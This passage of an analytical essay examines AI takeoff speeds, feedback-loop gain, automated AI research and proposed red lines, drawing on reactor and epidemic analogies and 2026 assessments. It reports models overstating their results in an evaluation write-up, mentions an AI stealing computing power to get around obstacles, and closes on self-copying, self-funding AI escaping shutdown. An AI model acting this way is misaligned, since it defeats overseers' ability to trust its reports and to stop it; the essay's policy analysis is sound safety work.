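Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI's effect on the world will build up gradually before it becomes extreme, a question researchers call takeoff speed. Each described what he expected in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a debate that began with an essay Christiano wrote in 2018.

Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the 3 or 4 per cent he gave as the current rate. He expected AI to become gradually more useful in many industries, investment to reach trillions of dollars, and AI to speed up its own development in stages. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of any powerful system should come first and already have a large effect. If some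 system could transform the world in a day, an earlier one that needed a month would already have done so.

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until an AI system suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation would keep earlier systems from changing the economy much, since designing a vaccine, for example, already takes little time compared with getting permission to sell it. He also argued that a slightly worse design can have a much smaller effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was an almost identical pile of uranium and graphite that did not sustain one. The decisive AI system might also be an odd prototype that few people had invested in, like the Wright brothers' aircraft.

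Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Both thought AI could eventually become powerful enough to transform the world very quickly. Yudkowsky accepted that any such system would have forerunners and that something about its development would look continuous in hindsight. Christiano accepted that jumps are easier in fields where few people have invested. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day began to. This is the problem of unwilling help again, and it means that a ban could create a jump if it held for years and then collapsed.

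They disagreed largely about which past events to compare AI with. In a follow-up discussion with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah supposed that about 5 per cent of technologies have an immediate, enormous effect, and saw no reason to put the chance far from that for AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered that such a base rate hardly matters once people are building something like a human mind, because general intelligence has already taken over the world once. The right comparison depends on whether general intelligence is a distinct thing that AI developers have yet to find or more of what they already have, and none of the participants could show which.

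The evidence since 2021 fits Christiano's account of the early stages better than Yudkowsky's. Coding assistants improved through many releases, as Christiano expected, and METR's time horizons have followed a fairly steady exponential. Large companies have also spent heavily on AI, and Yudkowsky had said that investment on the scale Christiano described was close to "prohibited" on his model. But Yudkowsky's view allows almost any pattern of progress before the end, so steady improvement counts against it only weakly. Christiano complained about this during the debate, pointing out that Yudkowsky could not win a bet on it until the world ended.

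Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one thing to bet on, the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He put the chance of a gold medal at 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. In 2025 models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given that result at least twice the probability Christiano had, which is a small win, but it concerns how fast AI improved, not whether it jumped. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved.

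Christiano's central prediction remains open, because the world economy has not yet doubled in four years. It could fail even without a jump in AI's abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Progress in that forecast is continuous, but it might be too fast for a four-year doubling to finish first.

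### Finding the place in advance

To set a limit just short of a sharp consequence, a government has to know what level of capability would produce it. In chess this is fairly easy, because people and programs are rated on the same scale and anyone can extend the trend to the champion's rating. When the consequence depends on a set of abilities, the government needs a complete list of them. General intelligence has neither an agreed scale nor such a list, and *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that nobody knows how far today's systems are from any threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their case for danger depends on thresholds, but they see the possibility of thresholds as a reason to act before anything looks alarming.

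A limit can allow for this ignorance by leaving a margin. Suppose a regulator wants to keep an AI system's expected score against some defender at 9 per cent or less, and its estimate of the defender's rating could be wrong by 500 points in either direction. The limit must then be 900 points below the estimate, 400 for the defender's lead and 500 for the possible error. If AI gains 50 points a year, the limit stops development 18 years before the most likely date of the crossing, and developers could complain throughout that the forbidden systems are harmless. If AI gains 500 points a year, the limit stops development less than two years before that date, but a regulator that had set it too high would have very little time to find out.

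## What changes when a feedback loop starts to sustain itself?

All feedback loops change character at a gain of one, where each round of change produces another of the same size. Nobody knows where the thresholds for general AI lie, but we can state this one without knowing what the loop is made of, which makes it the strongest general candidate for a natural break in AI progress.

A feedback loop's gain is how much of its input it returns each round. Suppose a company's AI tools save its engineers 100 hours. The engineers use that time to improve the tools, and the better tools save another 50 hours, so the gain is 0.5. If the gain stays at 0.5, the next rounds save 25 hours and then 12.5, and the total approaches 200 hours.

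When the gain *g* is below 1, the total effect of a push is the push multiplied by 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *g*). The multiple is 2 for a gain of 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. At a gain of exactly 1, called unity gain, every round is as large as the one before and the loop just sustains itself. Above 1, the sum has no limit, because the effect of a single round grows by a factor of *g*ⁿ after *n* rounds. After 100 rounds, it has grown by a factor of 2.7 for a gain of 1.01 and about 13,800 for a gain of 1.1.

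The difference matters most when people stop adding work. If the engineers add 100 hours of their own work every round and the gain is 0.9, the loop settles at 1,000 hours of work a round. When they leave, that amount falls by half in about seven rounds, and the loop eventually stops. With a gain of 1.1, the loop would keep growing without them, and anyone who wanted to stop it would have to break the loop itself.

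### Reactors

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Physicists call the gain of this loop the multiplication factor, *k*. A reactor with *k* below 1 can't keep a reaction going, but it still multiplies whatever neutrons it receives. *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication*, part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives the example of a source that emits 1,000 neutrons a second. The neutron level is 2,500 a second when *k* is 0.6 and 71,400 when *k* is 0.986.

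The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues were the first to raise *k* above 1 in such a loop, in Chicago in 1942. They stacked graphite and uranium in layers, and each layer raised *k* because fewer neutrons escaped before hitting another nucleus. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, reported the activity of a metal foil that the team left near the centre overnight. The foil gave 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 221 at layer 29, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. To predict the layer at which *k* would reach 1, Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. This quantity would fall to zero at that layer, and a line through its values at layers 51 and 54 reached zero at layer 56. The team put in strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, well before then and stopped building at layer 57.

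On 2 December, Fermi's team pulled out the last cadmium strip in stages. According to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the neutron level rose after each stage and then flattened out, until Fermi ordered the strip pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It climbed for 28 minutes, until the team shut the pile down. With all the cadmium out, *k* was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every minute or two and reached about half a watt.

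The reaction was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, some by a minute or more, as fragments of split nuclei decayed. Counting only the prompt neutrons, those released at once, *k* was 0.9946, so the reaction could not sustain itself without the late neutrons or grow faster than they arrived. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

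A reactor of this kind therefore has another threshold at a *k* of about 1.006, where the chain reaction can sustain itself without the late neutrons. Engineers call this prompt criticality. In 1961 a worker at SL-1, an experimental US Army reactor in Idaho, pulled the central control rod out too far by hand, which took the reactor past this threshold. The power surged within milliseconds, and all three men there died.

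Power reactors run at a *k* of 1, and operators go slightly above it whenever they raise the power, so nuclear engineers do not treat 1 as a forbidden line. The limit they design against is prompt criticality, where each round is too short for anyone to react. The length of a round matters in other loops too. At a gain of 1.1, a loop doubles in a little over seven rounds, which is about two weeks if a round takes two days and more than 14 years if it takes two years.

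### Epidemics

The gain of an epidemic is its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. This number is called *R*₀ when nobody is immune, and it falls as more people become immune. If *R*₀ is 3 and a share *p* of people are immune, each case infects an average of 3 × (1 − *p*) others, which equals 1 when two-thirds are immune. In general, the reproduction number falls to 1 when the immune share reaches 1 − 1/*R*₀. Estimates of *R*₀ for measles usually run from 12 to 18, so between 92 and 94 per cent of people must be immune to keep the disease from spreading.

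An epidemic also lowers its own gain, because people who recover are usually immune for a while. In the simplest model, in which everyone mixes with everyone else, a disease with an *R*₀ of 1.01 infects only about 2 per cent of the population before it dies out. The share rises to 18 per cent at an *R*₀ of 1.1, 58 per cent at 1.5 and 80 per cent at 2. An outbreak can grow only if *R*₀ is above 1, but the number of people who eventually catch the disease rises continuously from almost zero as *R*₀ passes that threshold.

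### How the idea reached AI

Alan Turing (1950) compared minds to nuclear reactors. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, since an idea presented to them produces less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but he admitted that the comparison was meant to encourage belief and was not a convincing argument.

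I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, turned the idea into an argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

The argument is weaker than "unquestionably" suggests. Every machine could design a better successor, and the total improvement could still be small. If each improvement is nine-tenths as large as the previous one, an endless series of improvements adds up to only ten times the first. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the missing premise a "proportionality thesis": an increase in a system's intelligence must produce an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can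 design, which means the gain must be at least 1.

Yudkowsky set out three views of how large the gain might be:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", the gain is below 1 because each further improvement takes exponentially more work. If the return on work *w* grows only as the logarithm of *w*, a system that puts in 100 units gets back 4.61. Reinvesting that raises the return to 4.65, and further rounds hardly change it.
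- In an "intelligence combustion", the gain is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI systems join that economy and gradually speed it up. Yudkowsky attributed this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- In an "intelligence explosion", the gain is well above 1 and the rounds are short. People have never been able to use the profits of science to redesign their own brains, but an AI system could rewrite its software or acquire more hardware without waiting for new chip factories.

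Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosion was that each substantial gain in human intelligence did not take exponentially more evolution. That is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but it concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and AI research may be easier or harder. He said that he did not intend the reactor as an argument by analogy. He also accepted that nobody understands minds well enough to calculate the point where the loop starts to sustain itself, as Fermi did for the reactor.

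### Why a crossing can pass unnoticed

Loops just below and just above unity behave almost identically at first. This is the running total when a push of 100 goes round three different loops:

| Rounds | Gain of 0.99 | Gain of 1.00 | Gain of 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 956 | 1,000 | 1,046 |
| 100 | 6,340 | 10,000 | 17,048 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | about 210 million |

After ten rounds, the highest total is only about 9 per cent above the lowest. If a round of AI development takes several months, ten rounds could take years.

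Very large effects can also come before a loop becomes self-sustaining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That pace is possible with a gain below 1. If people contribute one year's worth of progress each year and the gain is 0.95, the loop settles at 20 times the old rate, or a century of progress every five years, and a rule that forbade only self-sustaining loops would allow it.

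Chance makes the gain harder to estimate. If 100 infections lead to about 100 more, random variation alone will often move the ratio by 0.1, so one round isn't enough to tell whether the true gain is 0.95 or 1.05. With 10,000 infections, the typical error is still 0.01. Single cases are even less informative. When the reproduction number is 1.1, about 82 per cent of imported cases start chains that die out on their own, assuming the number of people each case infects varies at random. So a developer who sees one self-improving system stall learns little about whether the next one will.

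Outsiders may have even less evidence. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that recursive self-improvement could be difficult to detect early because it might not need many outside inputs. A government that tracked chip purchases, for example, would miss a loop driven by better software.

Fermi's pile shows that people can sometimes locate the threshold before they reach it. Reactor operators still do this routinely. In an example from DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication*, the count rate about doubles, from 42 to 83 a second, as *k* rises from 0.990 to 0.995. Each doubling means that the gap between *k* and 1 has shrunk by about half, so operators can tell how close they are.

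The method depends on conditions that AI development lacks. Fermi had a steady source of neutrons and could leave the pile alone until the count settled. Settling takes longer as the gain approaches 1. A loop with a steady push needs about 7 rounds to get within 1 per cent of its final level at a gain of 0.5, 44 rounds at 0.9 and roughly 460 at 0.99. AI developers change their models, staff and computing power long before then, so a rise in output could come from a higher gain or from a bigger push.

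Testing the parts of a loop separately is no substitute for testing the whole loop. Before building the pile, Fermi's colleagues measured samples of its materials and calculated how the whole would behave. The physicist Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, records that the pile reached its critical size at three-quarters of the height required by the most cautious estimates. According to Fermi, the sample measurements had been too low by 0.003 or 0.004, which is at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile's multiplication factor exceeded 1. The team avoided an accident because it also measured the whole pile as it grew. Most tests of AI systems give one model a set of separate tasks, which is closer to measuring the samples than to measuring the whole pile.

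### What moves the gain

A feedback loop's gain is a property of the whole arrangement, not of any one part. Inserting any single cadmium strip could bring the gain of Fermi's pile below 1 with all the uranium still in place. Changes in air pressure also affected the gain, so the operators had to move a rod by a centimetre or two to compensate.

The gain of a loop likewise depends on more than the AI model in it. The same model might sustain a loop of improvement at a company with plenty of chips but not at one without them. A program that copies itself stays below unity gain wherever defenders remove copies faster than it makes them. Defenders can therefore stop a loop from growing without blocking every step, much as a vaccination campaign can succeed without reaching everyone. But unity gain is awkward to write into a rule about models, because a model could pass every test and still become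 part of a self-sustaining loop a month later if its owner bought more chips or the defenders lost their funding.

Shortages and defences are also less dependable against AI systems than against neutrons. Uranium does not push a control rod back out, as Yudkowsky pointed out, but an AI system pursuing a goal might find a way around an obstacle, for example by stealing computing power if it runs short.

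Diminishing returns can bring the gain back below 1 after it has crossed. If a loop starts with a gain of 1.2, and the gain falls by 2 per cent each round as the easy improvements run out, the effect per round grows until about the tenth round, when it is 2.5 times its starting size. By about the nineteenth round, it is back to where it started. This loop sustained itself for a while, but nobody would call it an explosion. But a disease with an *R*₀ of 2 also runs into diminishing returns, and it infects 80 per cent of the population before it dies out. Diminishing returns are a good reason to expect a loop to end, but they don't show that it will end before doing serious harm.

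Physicists can count neutrons and doctors can count infections, but there is no agreed unit of intelligence, so the gain in AI depends on how progress is measured. Suppose four successive AI systems, each designed by the one before, can complete tasks that take a person 1, 2, 3.8 and 6.8 hours. Measured in hours, the improvements are 1, 1.8 and 3, so they are growing and the gain is above 1. Measured in doublings, they are 1, 0.93 and 0.84, so they are shrinking and the gain is below 1. The critical value is 1 on either scale, but whether the gain exceeds it depends on which scale is chosen. Estimates of the returns to software research, which the next section covers, also depend on this choice.

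### In what sense unity gain is natural

A feedback loop depends on outside pushes until its gain passes 1 (unity gain), after which it can grow without them. This threshold is a real break in the system's dynamics, not an arbitrary convention, and for things that people can count, changing the units would not move it.

No measured property jumps when the loop starts to sustain itself. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a supercritical reaction contains no special "superneutrons", only slightly more of the same material. The consequences don't generally change sharply at a gain of 1 either. The half-watt pile and the disease that infects 2 per cent of people both crossed that threshold without severe consequences. Severity depends on how far the gain rises above 1, how long it stays there and how short the rounds are. If the gain rises far above 1 and stays there for a long time, with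 short rounds, the crossing is the start of a disaster, but a regulator could not tell this from the crossing alone.

A threshold of 1 stands out in principle. The rule "no loop that keeps growing without people" sets the limit at "none", the kind Schelling thought easiest to hold. But rivals who agreed on the rule would still have to agree on whether someone had broken it, and a developer could honestly estimate 0.97 while a critic honestly estimated 1.03 from the same data.

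A more practical rule might require a slow step in every round of AI development, such as human approval before a new model helps design the next. Operators can similarly control a reactor with a gain above one because its chain reaction can't sustain itself without waiting for delayed neutrons. Inspectors could check whether an AI developer had completed the required step without estimating the developer's gain. Developers in a race would have a strong reason to make the step as short as possible, so the rule would also need to specify how long it must take and what the approvers must do.

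## Is automated AI research a natural line?

People who worry about a feedback loop with a gain above 1 usually have AI research in mind, because it produces AI systems and those systems increasingly carry it out. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many of them reasoned that faster research would bring every other risk forward. The usual name for this loop, recursive self-improvement, covers several different situations, and a limit that makes sense for one may be useless for another.

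### Four stages with one name

Leading AI companies don't agree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. According to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Fortune, some count any contribution by AI to improving models, and others count only AI that pursues improvement fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that a mild form has existed for years, because developers use each generation of models to help write the code for the next.

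At least four stages are worth keeping apart:

- AI helps researchers, who still do most of the work.
- AI does most of the tasks, while people choose the direction and do whatever is left.
- AI does all of the research, from choosing experiments to training the next model.
- Progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips, because each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

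Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to progress in roughly this order, from helping with research to fully automating it. Full automation does not guarantee accelerating progress, because a laboratory without people could still slow down as discoveries became harder to make.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 show how hard it can be to tell which stage a company has reached. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merges into its software. But in September the company announced that Claude was leading only 26 per cent of its model research and development, where "leading" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction, under human supervision.

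Even full automation of AI research could be hard to recognise. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This definition is clear, but a company could pass that point without dismissing anyone, because people who are worth less than the AI systems may still be worth their salaries. An inspector would then find the human researchers still employed.

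### Why the last human share matters

In the earlier example of a project with 100 equal tasks, automating 90 made the work 10 times as fast and automating 99 made it 100 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a fraction *s* of the work instant, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *s*). Halving the human share always doubles the speed, so no percentage stands out until 100, where the formula gives an infinite speed.

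Real research would not speed up infinitely, because AI also needs time to run experiments and train models. If AI does a share *s* of the work 20 times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/20). That comes to about 7 times at 90 per cent, 17 times at 99 per cent and 20 times at 100 per cent, so automating the last 1 per cent adds only about a fifth. Replacing the last human researcher is a sharp break only if AI does its part of the work extremely fast compared with people.

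The fraction *s* is also hard to measure, because it is a share of working time and companies tend to count other things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that an eightfold rise means researchers' total output more than doubled, assuming the code is as good as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

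Other estimates vary just as much. In a survey by METR (2026), workers thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast, though METR had some reasons to think even the lower figures were too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold gain as AI being as useful as letting every employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including in meetings. The essay calls this very unlikely for Claude Mythos Preview. If a law set its limit at, say, a tripling of researchers' productivity, people would therefore first dispute which of these quantities to use.

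### When automated research feeds itself

Economists use a simple model of how people find new ideas to study whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI does all the research. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. More labour makes *A* grow faster, but usually less than proportionally, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *A* also grows more slowly as it rises, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The model therefore makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^(−β), where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

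While people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to stop growth from slowing. Once AI does the research, the labour force, *L*, is the number of AI researchers the company's chips can run. Doubling software efficiency, *A*, lets the same chips run twice as many, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as *r* = λ/β being above 1.

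Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). With β at 0.5, small differences in λ have these effects:

| λ | *r* | Change in growth rate at each doubling of *A* | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | +7% | twice the original |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | none | unchanged |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −7% | half the original |

The ratio *r* is the gain of the software loop measured in doublings. As with other loops, it would be hard to notice *r* crossing 1, because a 7 per cent change in the time each doubling takes would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of research. A loop below the threshold is not necessarily safe either. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take a little under four years when *r* is 1.2 and about seven years when *r* is 0.8. In both cases software keeps improving without people,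 and governments might find even seven years too short.

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024) put it at roughly 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, a research institute, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). These figures are based on past progress by human researchers, whose computing power grew along with their numbers, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

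That uncertainty matters because an automated laboratory would have plenty of labour but might run short of chips for experiments. Suppose labour and computing power contribute equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If the number of chips stays the same, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 41 per cent. Keeping chips fixed therefore has the same effect as halving λ. In the table's first row, λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and *r* from 1.2 to 0.6, so growth slows by 13 per cent at each doubling instead of accelerating.

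People who expect an explosion can answer that better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If they can run twice as many, computing power for research has in effect doubled along with labour, and λ stays at 0.6. This answer is convincing for small experiments, but less so for ideas that researchers can test only in a full-sized training run, because developers make those runs bigger as their software improves. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues. Some of the researchers saw it as an engineering problem and others as a possible barrier to explosive growth.

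### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November and described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks at the company, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

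METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably mattered too when the acceleration began in late 2025. One possible cause is that Anthropic trained bigger models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility for Mythos Preview's jump in ability, and pointed out that progress might slow once compute returned to its trend. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its estimate of the speed-up still depends on which models it includes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 when models from other developers are added to the index.

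Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. It said the redactions protected "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, any line in this area would be hard to verify publicly, because the measurements needed to show that a developer had crossed it would also help its competitors advance.

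Public information can make progress look steady when it is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one step at Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only once Anthropic's internal models are included. Company statements are not a reliable substitute for internal information. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic, in the private version of the same document, called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

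Specialists did not expect the change either. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's findings to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect full automation of AI research in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

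Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies that researchers have sped up by much more. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to contribute three units instead of one to double the total from two to four. If finding algorithms depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also makes ideas harder to find sooner, so Cotra settled on roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

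Cotra's assumption about computing power also halves λ in the model of self-sustaining growth. If it holds, Anthropic's AI systems are already replacing an enormous amount of labour, but further labour is less likely to make progress self-accelerating. Anyone who cites the tenfold figure as a sign of an imminent explosion should consider both consequences.

The doubling is also weak evidence about *r*. While people are handing tasks over to AI, research labour grows because AI does a larger share of the tasks, so progress can speed up for years even if *r* is 0.8. The effect of *r* would be clear only after the handover was complete. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which makes a continued speed-up plausible but doesn't show whether it could sustain itself.

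Epoch AI tested something closer to full automation. In its InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), AI agents try to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models came closer without matching the human method, but they already knew of it.

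These results look inconsistent with METR's because the two organisations measured different things. METR estimated how fast a company works when people and AI work together, while Epoch AI tested whether AI could complete a whole research project alone. METR itself reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Fifteen of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues similarly distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which would also help to explain why the agents in Epoch AI's test judged their own work so favourably. InnovationEval has so far used only one human discovery for comparison, so the 15 per cent figure could be quite different with another.

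### The argument over a red line

Researchers who take the danger of automated AI research seriously disagree about whether to draw a line there. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, out of 182 invited. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine came from universities, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, which is weaker than a ban. Participants were split on whether such lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured measures to make AI research more transparent. The sample was not random, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the split is weak evidence of how common each view is, and the participants' reasons are more useful.

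One participant, who forecasts AI progress at a nonprofit, thought clarity and relevance inherently conflict: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. For example, a rule against AI writing more than half of a company's code would be concrete. Anthropic has passed that mark, yet METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe. A rule against self-sustaining acceleration would directly address the danger, but *r* can't be measured precisely enough to enforce it.

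A researcher at a leading company said that a threshold that sounds alarming in advance may turn out not to matter much when AI reaches it, in which case a ban would have blocked useful work for nothing. Another participant worried that a line could be drawn too early, holding back beneficial research, or too late to be of use. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance. One asked whether ordinary tools that optimise computer code would count as self-improvement.

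These objections are stronger for some of the four stages than for others. Help from AI is already routine, and the share of tasks AI does has no natural stopping point below 100 per cent. Full automation is the clearest place for a line because it allows Schelling's "none": no AI research without people. But it may come too late. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation, which could also contribute to a catastrophe. In the calculation with AI working 20 times as fast as people, a laboratory in which people still did 1 per cent of the work would obey the rule and go 17 times as fast as before.

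A crude line still has some merit. One former employee of a leading AI company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A company can argue with an expert panel about whether its latest system is dangerous, but it has less room to argue with a fixed rule. The participants who preferred transparency wanted mandatory reports on how far automation had gone and visibility into the models companies use only internally. Nobody outside a company could enforce a line without such reports, though the reports would not stop anything by themselves.

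Jackson, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Focusing on configurations is useful because the same model can be a programming assistant in one company and run a whole research programme in another. A rule could depend on whether AI chooses the experiments, whether it can start training runs and whether a person reviews the result before the next round. Inspectors could check these things more easily than they could estimate how much AI speeds up research, but companies could also change the configuration from one week to the next.

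Public calls for limits have been less specific. In September 2026 a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton published a white paper warning that a year's worth of AI progress could happen within weeks. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the group wanted governments to see how far AI research had been automated and to have ways of pausing or slowing it. These proposals would prepare governments to act but don't specify when they must. The group also accepted that such rapid progress was far from certain, since shortages of computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs might prevent it.

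Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, went further that month and urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, endorsed the demand on 28 September, the day the white paper appeared. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China. The statement doesn't define recursive self-improvement, so a company that uses AI to write most of its code couldn't tell from it whether to stop.

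Legislators can't leave the definition open in this way. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one of the "precursor" traits it lists. The list is meant to draw the line before AI becomes dangerous, but it makes the ban much wider. In November, the magazine *Reason* published *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, which objected that the Act would cover systems people already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) is a priority for the next Congress.

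The narrower ban has a clearer subject, but "AI that builds better AI" could describe any of the four stages. A broad reading would forbid the assistance that Thickstun says has gone on for years. If the ban covered only research done without people, a company could comply by keeping a few employees on each project. Congress could instead ban a specific act, such as an AI system starting a large training run that no person has approved. Inspectors could check that against a company's records. But AI systems could still improve their successors through better training data, better tools and many small runs without breaking the rule.

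## Is an AI that can copy and fund itself a natural line?

A company that automates its research still pays for the chips, so it can stop the research by cutting the funding. An AI system that rented servers with money it had earned would not depend on anyone's budget. If it could also start copies of itself, switching off one copy would leave the others running. The owner's decision would no longer be enough to stop the system, because somebody would have to find the copies and shut them down faster than new ones appeared.

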